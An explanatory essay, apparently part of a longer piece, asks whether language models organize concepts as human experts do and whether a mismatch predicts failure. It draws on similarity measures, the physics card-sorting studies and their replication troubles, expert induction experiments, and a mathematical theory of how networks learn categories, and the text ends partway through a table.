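# Do AI models organize concepts as domain experts do, and does a mismatch predict failure?

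## Concepts, categories and what counts as a mismatch

People and AI models both treat some things as more alike than others. Psychologists who study how people do this distinguish concepts from categories. *Concepts and Categories*, by Medin and Rips, defines a concept as a mental representation that picks out a set of things, and a category as the set itself. Categories let people infer things they haven't observed. Someone who recognizes a cylindrical object as a flashlight can infer that it holds batteries, has a switch and will give light, and someone who learns that white oaks contain phloem has some reason to think that other oaks do too.

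Training in a field changes how a person groups things. Physicians group illnesses by what goes wrong in the body, and physicists group problems by the principle that solves them. AI models such as large language models, which learn by predicting text, pick up their groupings from statistical patterns in that text. Researchers can measure whether these groupings agree with those of experts. People often make the stronger claim that a model which groups things differently from humans will make mistakes on cases unlike those it learned from.

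### Likeness as a number

A model stands for each word, image or problem by a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation, an embedding or a vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce the idea with the simplest possible version, in which the numbers are counts. For each of four words they count how often certain other words turn up close by in Wikipedia:

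| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a representation. Modern language models learn these numbers during training instead of getting them by counting, and a word's numbers change with the sentence around it, but similar things still get similar lists.

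The usual measure of how similar two lists are is the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (same direction). On the five counts above, cherry and strawberry score 0.97, digital and information score more than 0.99, and cherry and digital score 0.02. Strawberry's counts are far smaller than cherry's, but this hardly affects their score because the cosine depends on the proportions within each list, not the totals.

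*High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) notes that the cosines of modern sentence embeddings often fall in a narrow band, so a score of 0.8 means little without knowing what unrelated sentences score in the same model. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes a measure that gives the maximum score when the entries of two lists have the same rank order, even if their proportions differ, and reports that it follows human similarity judgments more closely than the cosine across 11 embedding models. In any study that relies on the cosine, some of the distance between a model and a group of people may therefore come from the measure itself.

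### Robins, nests and sparrows

"Robin" and "nest" often appear in the same sentence. "Robin" and "sparrow" need not, but both appear near words like "wings", "perched" and "sang", so either could replace the other in many sentences. Both patterns are called co-occurrence, and they are easy to confuse. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) distinguishes them using terms from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. Words that appear together, such as "wolf" and "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry", have a syntagmatic relation. Words that share neighbors, such as "hungry" and "thirsty", which could fill the same slot, have a paradigmatic relation. Sahlgren's main claim is that a model contains whichever relation its builder counted. Counting how often words appear together yields syntagmatic links, and counting the neighbors they share yields paradigmatic ones.

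Psychologists draw a similar distinction between things in the world. A robin and a sparrow have a taxonomic relation because they share properties and belong to the same category. A robin and a nest have a thematic relation because they interact in the same scene in different roles. The linguistic and psychological distinctions roughly correspond, since words that share neighbors tend to have taxonomic relations and words that appear together tend to have thematic ones. But "hot" and "cold" share most of their neighbors and mean opposite things, and simple distributional models have trouble telling antonyms from synonyms.

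A single cosine tends to blend the two relations. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cosines of single words with human ratings of 659 word pairs, scored separately for taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness. For BERT, an older language model, the rank correlation was 0.23 with similarity and 0.24 with relatedness, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. For a newer OpenAI embedding model, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.18. Both models' cosines correlated only weakly with both ratings, though words in isolation are a hard test for models that normally work with words in context.

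*Thematic relations in adults' concepts and categorization* reports experiments in which adults preferred thematic groupings when the thematic link was meaningful. Thematic grouping therefore shouldn't be treated as childish or defective, even though the textbook account is that children put bees with honey and adults put bees with flies. Which kind of grouping is more useful depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues found that topic models (programs that sort a body of text into themes) were better at routing documents to the right subject when their word groups had high thematic relatedness, and better at matching synonyms when the groups had high taxonomic similarity. Too much of either hurt performance on the other task.

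### Causal categories, and why text often gets them right

Some categories rest on neither kind of relation. The members of a causal category share a mechanism, whatever their subject matter. Goldwater and Gentner (2011), in *Analogy and Explanation in Learning Causal System Categories*, give population growth and the melting of polar ice as two members of one such category, positive feedback. More people have more children, which makes the population larger still. Less ice exposes darker sea and land, which absorb more heat and melt more ice. A population and an ice cap don't look alike, and they have no regular roles in the same scene.

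A system that learns from co-occurrence can often detect such categories at least in part, because causes produce statistical patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out the classic statement of this link, by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In Reichenbach's account, if two events A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, so that p(A and B) > p(A)p(B), then either one causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. In the second case, the correlation between A and B disappears once C is taken into account.

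Reichenbach's example is a theater troupe whose leading man and leading lady often eat at the same restaurant. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Bad food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights the probability is 0.1, so each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Someone who saw only the cast list could notice this excess without knowing about the restaurant.

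Medicine works in much the same way. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells strip the insulation from nerve fibers. De Canson (2026) argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that this one mechanism explains why vision loss, lesions on brain scans, a good response to immune-suppressing drugs and worsening disability tend to occur together. People who write about patients will also mention these things together, so a model trained on their writing could form a cluster that matches the disease without containing any information about how the damage happens. If a model's categories match an expert's, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured the expert's reasons for them.

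Co-occurrence does not always reflect causal structure. Things can share an obvious feature without sharing a mechanism. De Canson points out that cases physicians label "fever of unknown origin" have only a symptom in common. A correlation can also leave open what would happen if someone intervened. Barometers fall before storms because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the mercury down by hand brings no rain, but the correlation alone would look the same if one caused the other. Some correlations have no causal source at all. A dart that lands in a small circle must, by geometry, also land in the larger circle around it. Philosophers still argue over how far Reichenbach's principle holds, which says that when two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a common cause.

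The most important case for expert categories is a mechanism that recurs in fields with little shared vocabulary. Gentner and Rottman (2006), in *Expertise Effects on Sorting Strategies of Causal Phenomena*, wrote 25 short descriptions of real phenomena, one for each combination of five causal types and five subjects such as economics. They scored how related the texts were with Latent Semantic Analysis, an early method that represents words based on the passages they occur in. Descriptions with the same causal structure had an average score of 0.10, compared with 0.21 for descriptions from the same subject. Gentner and Rottman had used the method while writing to keep texts of the same causal type from sounding alike, so the gap shows that texts can share a mechanism without similar wording, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary prose.

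### Four physics problems

These problems illustrate the difference. In each one, a block moves without friction, and the springs lie on a level table.

| | Solved by conservation of energy | Solved by Newton's second law |
|---|---|---|
| Incline | A: How fast is the block moving at the bottom of the slope? | B: What is the block's acceleration down the slope? |
| Spring | C: How fast is the block moving when the compressed spring has pushed it away? | D: What is the block's acceleration at the moment of release? |

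A physics problem's surface features are the things it mentions, such as an incline or a spring, and its deep structure is the principle that solves it. A novice pairs two incline problems even when different principles solve them, while an expert pairs an incline problem with a spring problem when the same principle solves both. Psychologists documented this difference among physics students and physicists in the early 1980s.

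Text could lead a model to group the problems either way. A and B share the words "block" and "slope", which favors the novice's pairs. But textbooks tend to put energy problems in one chapter and force problems in another, so over longer stretches of text A and C appear in similar contexts. Sahlgren makes the general point that results depend on how much surrounding text is counted.

Suppose that a model represents each problem by four numbers, for incline, spring, energy and Newton's law, with weight s on the object and weight d on the principle. Then A = (s, 0, d, 0), B = (s, 0, 0, d) and C = (0, s, d, 0). The cosine of A and B is s²/(s² + d²), and the cosine of A and C is d²/(s² + d²). With s = 2 and d = 1, A and B score 0.8 while A and C score 0.2, so the model looks like a novice. With s = 1 and d = 2, the scores are reversed and the model looks like an expert. In both cases, the last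 two numbers identify the principle perfectly. A model can therefore encode which principle applies to each problem and still show a novice's pattern of similarity between problems.

### Where to look for a model's grouping

Researchers can measure how a model groups concepts in three ways. They can compute similarities between the model's internal representations, as with the cosines above. They can ask the model to sort the items, or to say which two of three belong together. Or they can teach it something new about one item and see which other items it applies the new information to, which psychologists call property induction when they test people.

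The three may not agree, and in people they sometimes don't. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (Coley, Shafto and colleagues) describes an experiment in which commercial fishermen and undergraduates heard that two sea creatures shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and then chose which other creatures would have it. For both the property and the disease, the undergraduates chose creatures that were similar overall, as measured by an earlier sorting task. The fishermen did the same for the property, but for the disease they used the food chain, choosing especially animals that prey on the infected ones. How people sorted the creatures would therefore have been a poor guide to the fishermen's guesses about disease.

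The physics problems have the same feature. If a learner is told that problem A can be solved by comparing the start and end of the motion, it should infer that the same is true of C, which the expert groups with A. But the novice's grouping of A with B gives the right inference when the learner is told that the answer to A would change on the Moon, because gravity drives the block down the slope and plays no part in the push of a level spring. Expert groupings are the right standard for particular purposes, and a good learner needs more than one way to group problems.

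For this reason, a mismatch must be defined narrowly, as a measured difference between how a model and a stated group of people sort the same items. A model that pairs A with B matches beginners but not physicists. The instructions also matter, since "sort these problems" and "sort these problems by how you would solve them" are different requests. Disagreement among the people matters too, because it limits how well any model could match them.

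### Two claims and what would count against them

Testing the claim that models group things differently from experts requires items whose surface features suggest one grouping and whose deep structure suggests another. Robins and sparrows can't test it, because every plausible scheme groups them together. If models given items like the four problems paired A with C and B with D about as reliably as experts agree with one another, that would be evidence against the claim. If models chose those pairs when asked to sort, but the cosine similarities between their internal representations still placed A closer to B, the claim would hold only for those similarities.

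The claim that mismatch predicts failure is harder to test. Failure here means brittle generalization, where a model does well on familiar cases but worse when the wording, context or source of the data changes and the underlying problem stays the same. If a model groups problems as novices do, then after learning the energy method on A, it should misapply the method to B and fail to apply it to C. It would count against the claim if models that pair A with B still solved all four problems under any rewording, or if further training brought a model's grouping closer to that of experts without changing its errors. A correlation across many models, in either direction, would be weaker evidence than it looks, since a larger model may agree with experts more and fail less simply because it has had more training.

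## How human experts group and generalize

Much of the evidence that training changes how people group things comes from card sorting. An experimenter writes each item on a card, asks people to put the cards that belong together into piles, and looks at which items they grouped. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) used this method with physics problems, and later studies of expertise in many fields copied it.

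### Physicists, beginners and 24 problems

The experts were eight advanced PhD students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 problems from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters, according to how they would solve them. They had no pencil and paper, so they couldn't work out a problem before placing it. They then sorted the problems again and explained their groups.

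Experts and novices grouped different problems together, though they made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average) and both groups came close to reproducing their piles on the second try. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved with conservation of energy, and six paired two that require Newton's second law.

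The names people gave their piles differed too. The table lists the four largest categories in each group, with the number of problems people put in each, out of 192 (24 problems sorted by each of eight people).

| Experts' categories | Problems | Novices' categories | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 36 | Angular motion | 39 |
| Energy principles | 33 | Springs | 17 |
| Momentum principles | 30 | Inclined planes | 15 |
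| Angular motion | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 11 |

The split isn't absolute. "Angular motion" is on both lists, and two of the eight experts also had a pile for springs. Experts took longer over the first sort, 45 seconds per problem against 30, perhaps because they had to work out which principle applied before placing a card.

Chi and colleagues then created 20 more problems that crossed objects with principles, much like the four block problems described earlier. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice with one mechanics course sorted the problems by object, with piles such as "Always a block of some mass hanging down". The novice also labeled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording was about energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor, who had already thought about how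 to solve the problems, sorted all but one by the intended principles. A fourth-year physics major fell in between, with piles such as "Force problems that involve springs". Each of these results comes from one person, so they illustrate the difference between experts and novices better than they measure it.

Experts seem to categorize problems by what they infer from the words, not by noticing different words. When Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard each physics problem was, the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. One expert read that a block "is dropped from a height" and at once considered conservation of energy, then read on to check that the motion had a definite start and end and that no energy was lost to friction. A novice given the same problem thought of an equation for gravity and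 an equation for springs, and set the two forces equal. Experts often explained their choices by features that the problem's text doesn't mention, such as a "before and after situation". A system that learns from text therefore has access to the same cues as a physicist, but it has to learn what they imply.

### Trouble repeating the result

This famous experiment is "notoriously difficult to replicate", according to *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), which gave a version of the task to a language model. One obstacle is that most of the original cards no longer exist. Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, could recover only seven of the problems. They gave sets of 25 problems, with some sets including those seven, to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, graduate students, and faculty.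 Many students in the calculus-based introductory courses produced categories as good as those of graduate students. The seven original problems were also harder than the rest, which may have made the 1981 novices look worse.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) review other attempts to repeat the experiment in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*. In one, the physics educator Henry Veldhuis tested 94 introductory students and 20 professors. He could draw no conclusion from ordinary textbook problems, even when the set imitated the original one. The professors sorted by principle, as expected, only when every problem in a set combined exactly one principle with exactly one surface feature. Even on those sets, the students did something more complex than sort by surface features. Wolf and colleagues also say that most attempts to repeat the experiment fail and that the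 failures go unpublished, though their evidence is an informal survey of researchers in the field.

In their own experiment, 18 professors and 23 students sorted 50 problems. The number of piles didn't distinguish the groups, and neither did the size of the largest pile. To compare what was in the piles, Wolf and colleagues defined a distance between two people's sorts. If Xᵢⱼ is the number of piles in which one person put problems i and j together, and Yᵢⱼ is the same number for another person, the distance is

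d = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Xᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ|

The sum is halved because it counts every pair twice. In effect, the distance is the number of pairs that one person put together and the other kept apart.

An expert sorts the four block problems into the piles AC and BD, and a novice sorts them into AB and CD. They disagree about these four pairs, so the distance between their sorts is 4. Suppose that one person puts all four problems in a single pile and another gives each problem its own pile. The first person has joined six pairs and the second has joined none, so the distance is 6. A difference in how finely people sort can therefore produce a larger distance than a difference in their knowledge of physics.

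Something like this happened in the real data. The largest source of variation was whether people made a few big piles or many small ones. Wolf and colleagues call the first group "stackers" and the second "spreaders", and they found both among professors and students. Expertise was only the second-largest source. Some of this probably comes from the measure, since a pile of n problems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives big piles a lot of weight. But people do seem to have sorting styles. *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?* (2025), a study of 160 people, reports that personality and cognitive reflection (roughly, the habit of checking a first intuition) can affect how people sort.

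The choice of problems matters at least as much. In *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) recalculated the difference between professors' and students' existing sorts using only some of the problems. Across 40,000 random subsets of five problems and 275,000 subsets of ten, the separation between the groups ranged from negligible to almost total. The subsets that separated them best drew on many chapters, called for different kinds of solution procedure, and contained easy problems. These features and one other property of the problems accounted for about 43% of the variation among the ten-problem subsets. People might sort ten problems differently if they saw only those ten, so this reanalysis can't replace new experiments. Wolf concludes that the problem set has to be carefully "rigged" for the experiment to work.

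I wouldn't conclude from this that the original contrast was an accident, since it returns when grouping the cards by object and grouping them by principle give different results. The experiment shows what experts can see in such cases, but it doesn't estimate how often experts and novices disagree about ordinary problems. A model's result on one set of cards is similarly hard to interpret unless experts and novices have sorted the same set.

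### Mechanisms that cross subjects

Physics textbooks already group problems by principle, so a student could learn how experts group them from the chapter headings. Mechanisms that recur in unrelated subjects make a harder test. Gentner and Rottman used their 25 descriptions, one for each combination of five causal types and five subjects, to test whether science students would notice such mechanisms. Each participant received five descriptions as examples, each with a different causal type and subject, and placed each of the other 20 with one of the examples or in a pile marked "Other". A participant could match an example of negative feedback in economics with other descriptions from economics or with other descriptions of negative feedback. *Spatial analogies pervade complex relational reasoning*, which uses a version of this task, notes that the examples leave the choice of category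 open.

The experts, students in physics and in an integrated science program, matched more cards by causal type than by subject. The novices, introductory psychology students, did the reverse. The statistical evidence was thin because the p-values of 0.02 and 0.03 come from one-tailed tests, and two-tailed tests would put both at about 0.05. But the full study, *Causal Systems Categories* (2012), found the same pattern. *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* (Kessler, Proske and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts in that study recognized the causal types even in fields outside their own, such as economics.

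Students who already notice mechanisms may be more likely to choose science, so these comparisons alone can't show that training causes the difference. Goldwater and Gentner therefore trained people directly. Kessler and colleagues report that the most effective training explained each causal type and then guided people in comparing matching examples. Afterward, people were better at recognizing the same types in new descriptions.

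A program that relied only on text co-occurrence would tend to sort these cards as the novices did, since Latent Semantic Analysis rated descriptions from the same subject about twice as related as descriptions with the same causal type. Like the novices, it would also merge mechanical and electrical engineering, since descriptions from those two fields had an average score of 0.18, almost as high as the 0.21 for descriptions from a single subject.

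The experts' sorts also departed from the causal grouping in three places, and unusually high text scores could explain two of them. But Gentner and Rottman worded the cards to keep text scores low between those that shared a mechanism, so a modern language model would not necessarily fail in the same way.

### From sorting to inference

Experts differ from novices even more when they extend new information from one thing to others. Many theories of how people do this start from similarity. If sparrows and cats both have some unfamiliar property, that seems better evidence that all animals have it than if sparrows and blue jays do, because sparrows and cats cover more of the animal kingdom. Psychologists call this preference for varied evidence the diversity principle, and someone who reasons from similarity alone should nearly always follow it.

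Coley and colleagues describe an experiment that compared undergraduates in Michigan with the Itza' Maya of lowland Guatemala, who live off local plants and animals and know them well. People in each place heard about two pairs of local mammals, one pair similar and the other dissimilar according to an earlier sorting task. Each pair had a different new disease, and participants judged which disease was more likely to affect "all mammals around here". The undergraduates chose the dissimilar pair's disease 96% of the time, compared with 38% for the Maya.

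Some Maya explained their choices by saying that very different animals were unlikely to catch the same disease. Others pointed out that similar animals can live in different habitats and so spread a disease widely. These answers draw on facts about disease that the diversity principle leaves out, so they look like mistakes when judged by that principle alone.

The two groups also differed in culture and schooling, so a further experiment tested tree experts in the United States with similar questions. They didn't choose the more varied pair significantly more often than chance either, and 56% of their justifications mentioned causal or ecological factors, such as where the trees grow or how well they resist disease. Expertise can therefore weaken the preference for varied evidence even among people from the same country.

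These experiments all used questions about diseases, so they don't show whether experts always reason about causes or do so only when the question calls for it. The fishermen described earlier help to settle this, since they used the food chain for a disease but overall similarity for an unnamed property. They were not especially likely to extend the disease from an infected animal to its prey, which fits the belief that animals catch it by eating others. Even their guesses about disease still correlated with similarity, though more weakly, so they had kept their old way of grouping sea creatures when they added the new one.

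Experts may also need time to use what they know. Coley and colleagues asked Boston-area musicians and composers, and people with little musical training, to sort composers by style. They then had people rate arguments from 1 to 7. A typical strong argument, judged by similarity, was that Beethoven and Bach use some technique, so Mozart does too. A weak one used Bob Marley and John Lennon instead of Beethoven and Bach.

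| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, with time to think | 4.45 | 2.80 | 1.65 |
| Experts, with time to think | 4.18 | 3.53 | 0.65 |
| Novices, under time pressure | 4.02 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| Experts, under time pressure | 4.24 | 3.02 | 1.22 |

When experts had time to think, their ratings of strong and weak arguments didn't differ reliably. One expert explained that Mozart and the rock singer Bon Jovi are quite alike because both rely on a strong beat. Under time pressure, a new group of experts followed similarity about as closely as novices did. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the change is consistent with experts using similarity as a quick default and taking longer to think of other relations.

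This flexibility doesn't carry over to every subject. Coley and colleagues also tested 186 undergraduates on animals and on alcoholic drinks, a subject they expected the students to know well. For drinks, students gave more causal explanations when asked about what makes a person sick than when asked about which drinks contain an unknown chemical, but for animals the kind of property made no difference. Students still chose varied evidence when they reasoned about alcohol, and did so more consistently for sickness than for the chemical. Knowing a subject therefore leads people more consistently to pay attention to which property is in question than to rely less on similarity.

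One expert can therefore group the same items correctly in several ways, so a comparison with a model has to specify the question as well as the expert.

### Which expert should a model match?

Experts in the same subject can also differ from one another. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) studied 24 people from the Chicago area who worked with trees: five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten park maintenance workers. All had earlier sorted the names of 48 species, putting together "the trees that go together by nature".

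The taxonomists' sorts correlated at 0.97 with the scientific classification, and none of their groups reflected a practical goal. Landscapers made the most such groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Most groups in the whole sample still followed botanical likeness, so the professions disagreed about only part of the structure.

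The way experts sort items also doesn't reveal everything they use to reason about or judge them. When landscapers reasoned about unfamiliar properties of trees, they relied on scientific groups instead of their practical ones, while maintenance workers used the same groups for sorting and reasoning. Lynch and colleagues then asked all the participants to rate how good an example of a tree each species was. Taxonomists rated tall trees higher and weedy ones lower, although neither height nor weediness had visibly affected how they sorted the trees.

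Undergraduates rated the same 48 species mostly by familiarity. The one exception was the Amur maple, which they ranked as the best example of a tree although few of them had heard of it. The experts ranked it 46th. The Amur maple is a small tree, but the students probably assumed from its name that it resembled the maples they knew.

If a model grouped these species exactly as the scientific classification does, its groupings would match the taxonomists' and differ in part from the maintenance workers'. Whether that is a defect depends on what the model is used for. Botanical relationships are a sensible basis for guessing which trees contain an unfamiliar chemical, but a city that wants to know which trees will drop branches on the sidewalk should consult the maintenance workers.

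Introductory physics is an easier case because its experts largely agree. When Chi and colleagues asked two physicists for the basic approach to each of 20 problems, they seemed to disagree on only three, and only about whether work counts as part of energy conservation. Experts agree less on harder material. Wolf and colleagues describe a study of quantum mechanics problems in which faculty members sometimes preferred another person's categories to their own.

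### Do people who sort by principle solve more problems?

In people, a mismatch with how experts group problems has been linked to worse problem solving. Experts sort problems by principle and solve more of them than novices do, but the two groups differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, 1989) compared novices with the same level of experience. To judge whether two mechanics problems had similar solutions, some relied mainly on surface features, while others made more use of principles. Those who made more use of principles categorized problems more as experts do and also scored higher in problem solving.

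We would expect this result if grouping by principle helps people find solutions, but also if the stronger students were simply better at both tasks. Hardiman and colleagues also found that experts and novices differ in degree. Surface similarity clearly hurt the experts' judgments, and novices could use principles under some conditions.

One way to separate these explanations is to change how people group problems and see whether their problem solving changes. Kessler and colleagues tried this with 183 people, who received training in recognizing causal types, a tutorial on how systems of each type behave, both, or neither. Everyone then worked with simulated systems, first exploring a system to discover what affected what and then trying to control it.

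People who ended up sorting by causal type did better than those who didn't. But among people who had the training without the tutorial, those who sorted causally beat the control group only at exploring the systems, not at controlling them. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found that the training affected performance only indirectly, through people whose sorting had changed. Those people may have been quicker learners to begin with, so even these experiments don't fully isolate the effect of grouping.

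The difference between exploring and controlling fits psychologist Laura Novick's account of problem solving, which Kessler and colleagues use. People may fail to reuse an old solution because they don't remember it, because an old problem that only looks similar distracts them, or because they don't know how to apply it. Grouping problems by principle should help with memory and distraction, but applying a solution takes further knowledge. In the control phase, the simulation showed people the correct causal structure, so recognizing it no longer gave anyone an advantage. If the same holds for models, grouping problems as novices do should do the most harm when a model has to identify the type of problem itself, and much less when the wording reveals the method.

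## How learning to predict text produces categories

Physics students learn to group problems by principle from teachers and textbooks that name the principles. A language model learns its groupings with much less help. For most of its training, it only predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in a text, and categories form as a side effect.

### Why shared properties pull items together

Consider a small network that reads the name of an item and predicts its properties. It keeps a list of numbers h for each item and a list w for each property. To predict whether an item has a property, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives h·w. The right answer is 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The error is the right answer minus the prediction, and after each example the network adjusts both lists:

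change in h = λ × error × w

change in w = λ × error × h

The small number λ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose the network predicts too weakly that robins move. Training corrects this by shifting the lists of numbers for "robin" and "moves" toward each other. When the network later learns that salmon move, the list for "salmon" also shifts toward the list for "moves", which now slightly resembles the one for "robin". The lists for "robin" and "salmon" therefore become more alike, even if no sentence mentions both.

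In a language model, the possible next words correspond to the properties. The analogy is loose, because a real model has many layers and represents the same word differently in different sentences. But *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyzes a simplified version of next-word training and finds a similar process. In effect, the simplified model breaks down a large table of which words do and don't follow each context into underlying patterns, and learns the strongest patterns first.

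### Four living things

A small example shows what these patterns look like.

| | Properties |
|---|---|
| Robin | grows, moves, flies |
| Salmon | grows, moves, swims |
| Rose | grows, has roots, has petals |
| Oak | grows, has roots, has bark |

Counting the properties that each pair shares gives an overlap matrix:

| | Robin | Salmon | Rose | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
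| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix is a sum of four simpler patterns, called components. Each component gives every item a positive, negative or zero score, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the overlap it accounts for. Multiplying the matrix by a component returns the same component, scaled by the eigenvalue. For example, the component that separates animals from plants scores robin and salmon +1 and rose and oak −1. Multiplying robin's row of the matrix by these scores gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is 3 times robin's score. The other rows work the same way, so the eigenvalue is 3.

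| Component | Robin | Salmon | Rose | Oak | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | + | + | + | + | 7 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 3 |
| Robin against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rose against oak | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

The words "animal" and "plant" appear nowhere in the data. The distinction between them comes entirely from which properties occur together.

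### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use almost the same example to work out the order in which a network learns such components. Their network has two layers of adjustable weights, like the one above, and starts out knowing almost nothing. The time it takes to learn a component is approximately

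t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

where s is the component's strength (its singular value, which is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue), ε is the tiny strength it has at the start, and τ sets the time scale. In the example, the strengths are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1. If we use these numbers for s and set ε to 0.01, the network learns what all living things share by time 2.1τ, the difference between animals and plants by 3.0τ, and the two finer distinctions by 4.6τ.

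This order depends on having two layers. In a network with one layer of weights, the time to learn a component is τ ln(s/ε), so the network learns all the components at nearly the same time.

Learning broad distinctions first causes temporary mistakes. The table shows how strongly the network predicts that each item flies, assuming it finishes each stage before the next begins.

| | After "all living things" | After "animals against plants" | After the finer distinctions |
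|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Salmon | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rose | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Partway through training, the network's prediction that salmon fly is stronger than it was at the start, although nothing in the data supports it. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

The same numbers determine how far the network extends a new fact, because in this network that depends only on the similarity between representations. If someone teaches the trained network a new property of robins by adjusting only the weights for that property, it predicts the property for another item j with strength h_j·h_robin / ‖h_robin‖². In the example, this is 0.37 for salmon and 0.14 for oaks. If the property is added when the network has learned only the two broadest components, the strengths are 1 for salmon and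 0.21 for oaks. The network therefore extends new facts more narrowly as it learns, as children do.

Some evidence suggests that language models also learn broad patterns first. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) followed GPT-2 small, an early language model, through training. When the model learned a grammatical construction, behavior common to a whole class of words appeared before behavior specific to single words, and new behaviors appeared abruptly, one after another. The study examined linguistic categories, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't show that the model learned "animal" before "bird".

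"Broad" here means that a distinction accounts for a lot of the overlap in the data, which needn't make it important to an expert. Saxe and colleagues also calculate when a category is too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose a category has K_o members and K_f characteristic features, in a data set of N_o items and N_f features. Each characteristic feature occurs in a member with probability p, and features otherwise occur with probability q. The network learns the category only if

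(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1

With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a category of 40 items with 40 characteristic features scores 1.26, so the network can find it. With 20 characteristic features, it scores 0.63 and the network misses it. The network may well miss a mechanism such as positive feedback for the same reason, because it recurs in subjects that share little vocabulary. The exact threshold holds only for this simple network, and Saxe and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover the deduction of causal structure.

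### When context outweighs kind

Text about robins mentions where they live as well as the properties listed for the four living things. Suppose "robin" and "oak" both often appear near "forest" and "nest". If we count these words as two more features of each, robin and oak share three of their five features, and their cosine rises from 0.33 to 3/5 = 0.60. The cosine of robin and salmon falls from 0.67 to 2/√15 = 0.52, so by this measure a robin is more like an oak than like a salmon.

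The new overlap matrix has eigenvalues 9.61, 3, 2.39 and 1. The component that separates animals from plants is unchanged, with eigenvalue 3. The component with eigenvalue 2.39 is new and separates robin and oak from salmon and rose. If robin and oak shared five context words instead of two, this new component would be stronger than the one for animals and plants, so the network would learn it first. Saxe and colleagues call this pattern cross-cutting structure, and give the example of male and female, which links animals and plants that are far apart in the hierarchy.

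As with the four block problems, a model can represent a category well even when its overall similarities follow something else. But this network bases its guesses on overall similarity, so if it learned a new fact about robins after training on the enlarged data, it would extend the fact to oaks with strength 0.34 and to salmon with only 0.25. That would be sensible for a fact about exposure to forest fires but a mistake for one about having a heart. The fishermen described earlier used either similarity or the food chain depending on the question, but this network can't switch.

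The same sentences can produce weaker or stronger categories in a model, depending partly on how researchers prepare the text. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, trained small models on 10 million or 100 million words, either as ordinary text or as strings of speech sounds. They examined how the models organized 68 words that children learn early, from categories such as animals, food and clothing. The models trained on speech sounds with added marks for phrase boundaries and intonation organized the words best by category.

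### Hierarchies as directions

In Saxe and colleagues' theory, each component becomes a direction in the space of representations. After training, the four living things have these coordinates, up to a rotation and an overall scale:

| | Living thing | Animal or plant | Robin or salmon | Rose or oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0 |
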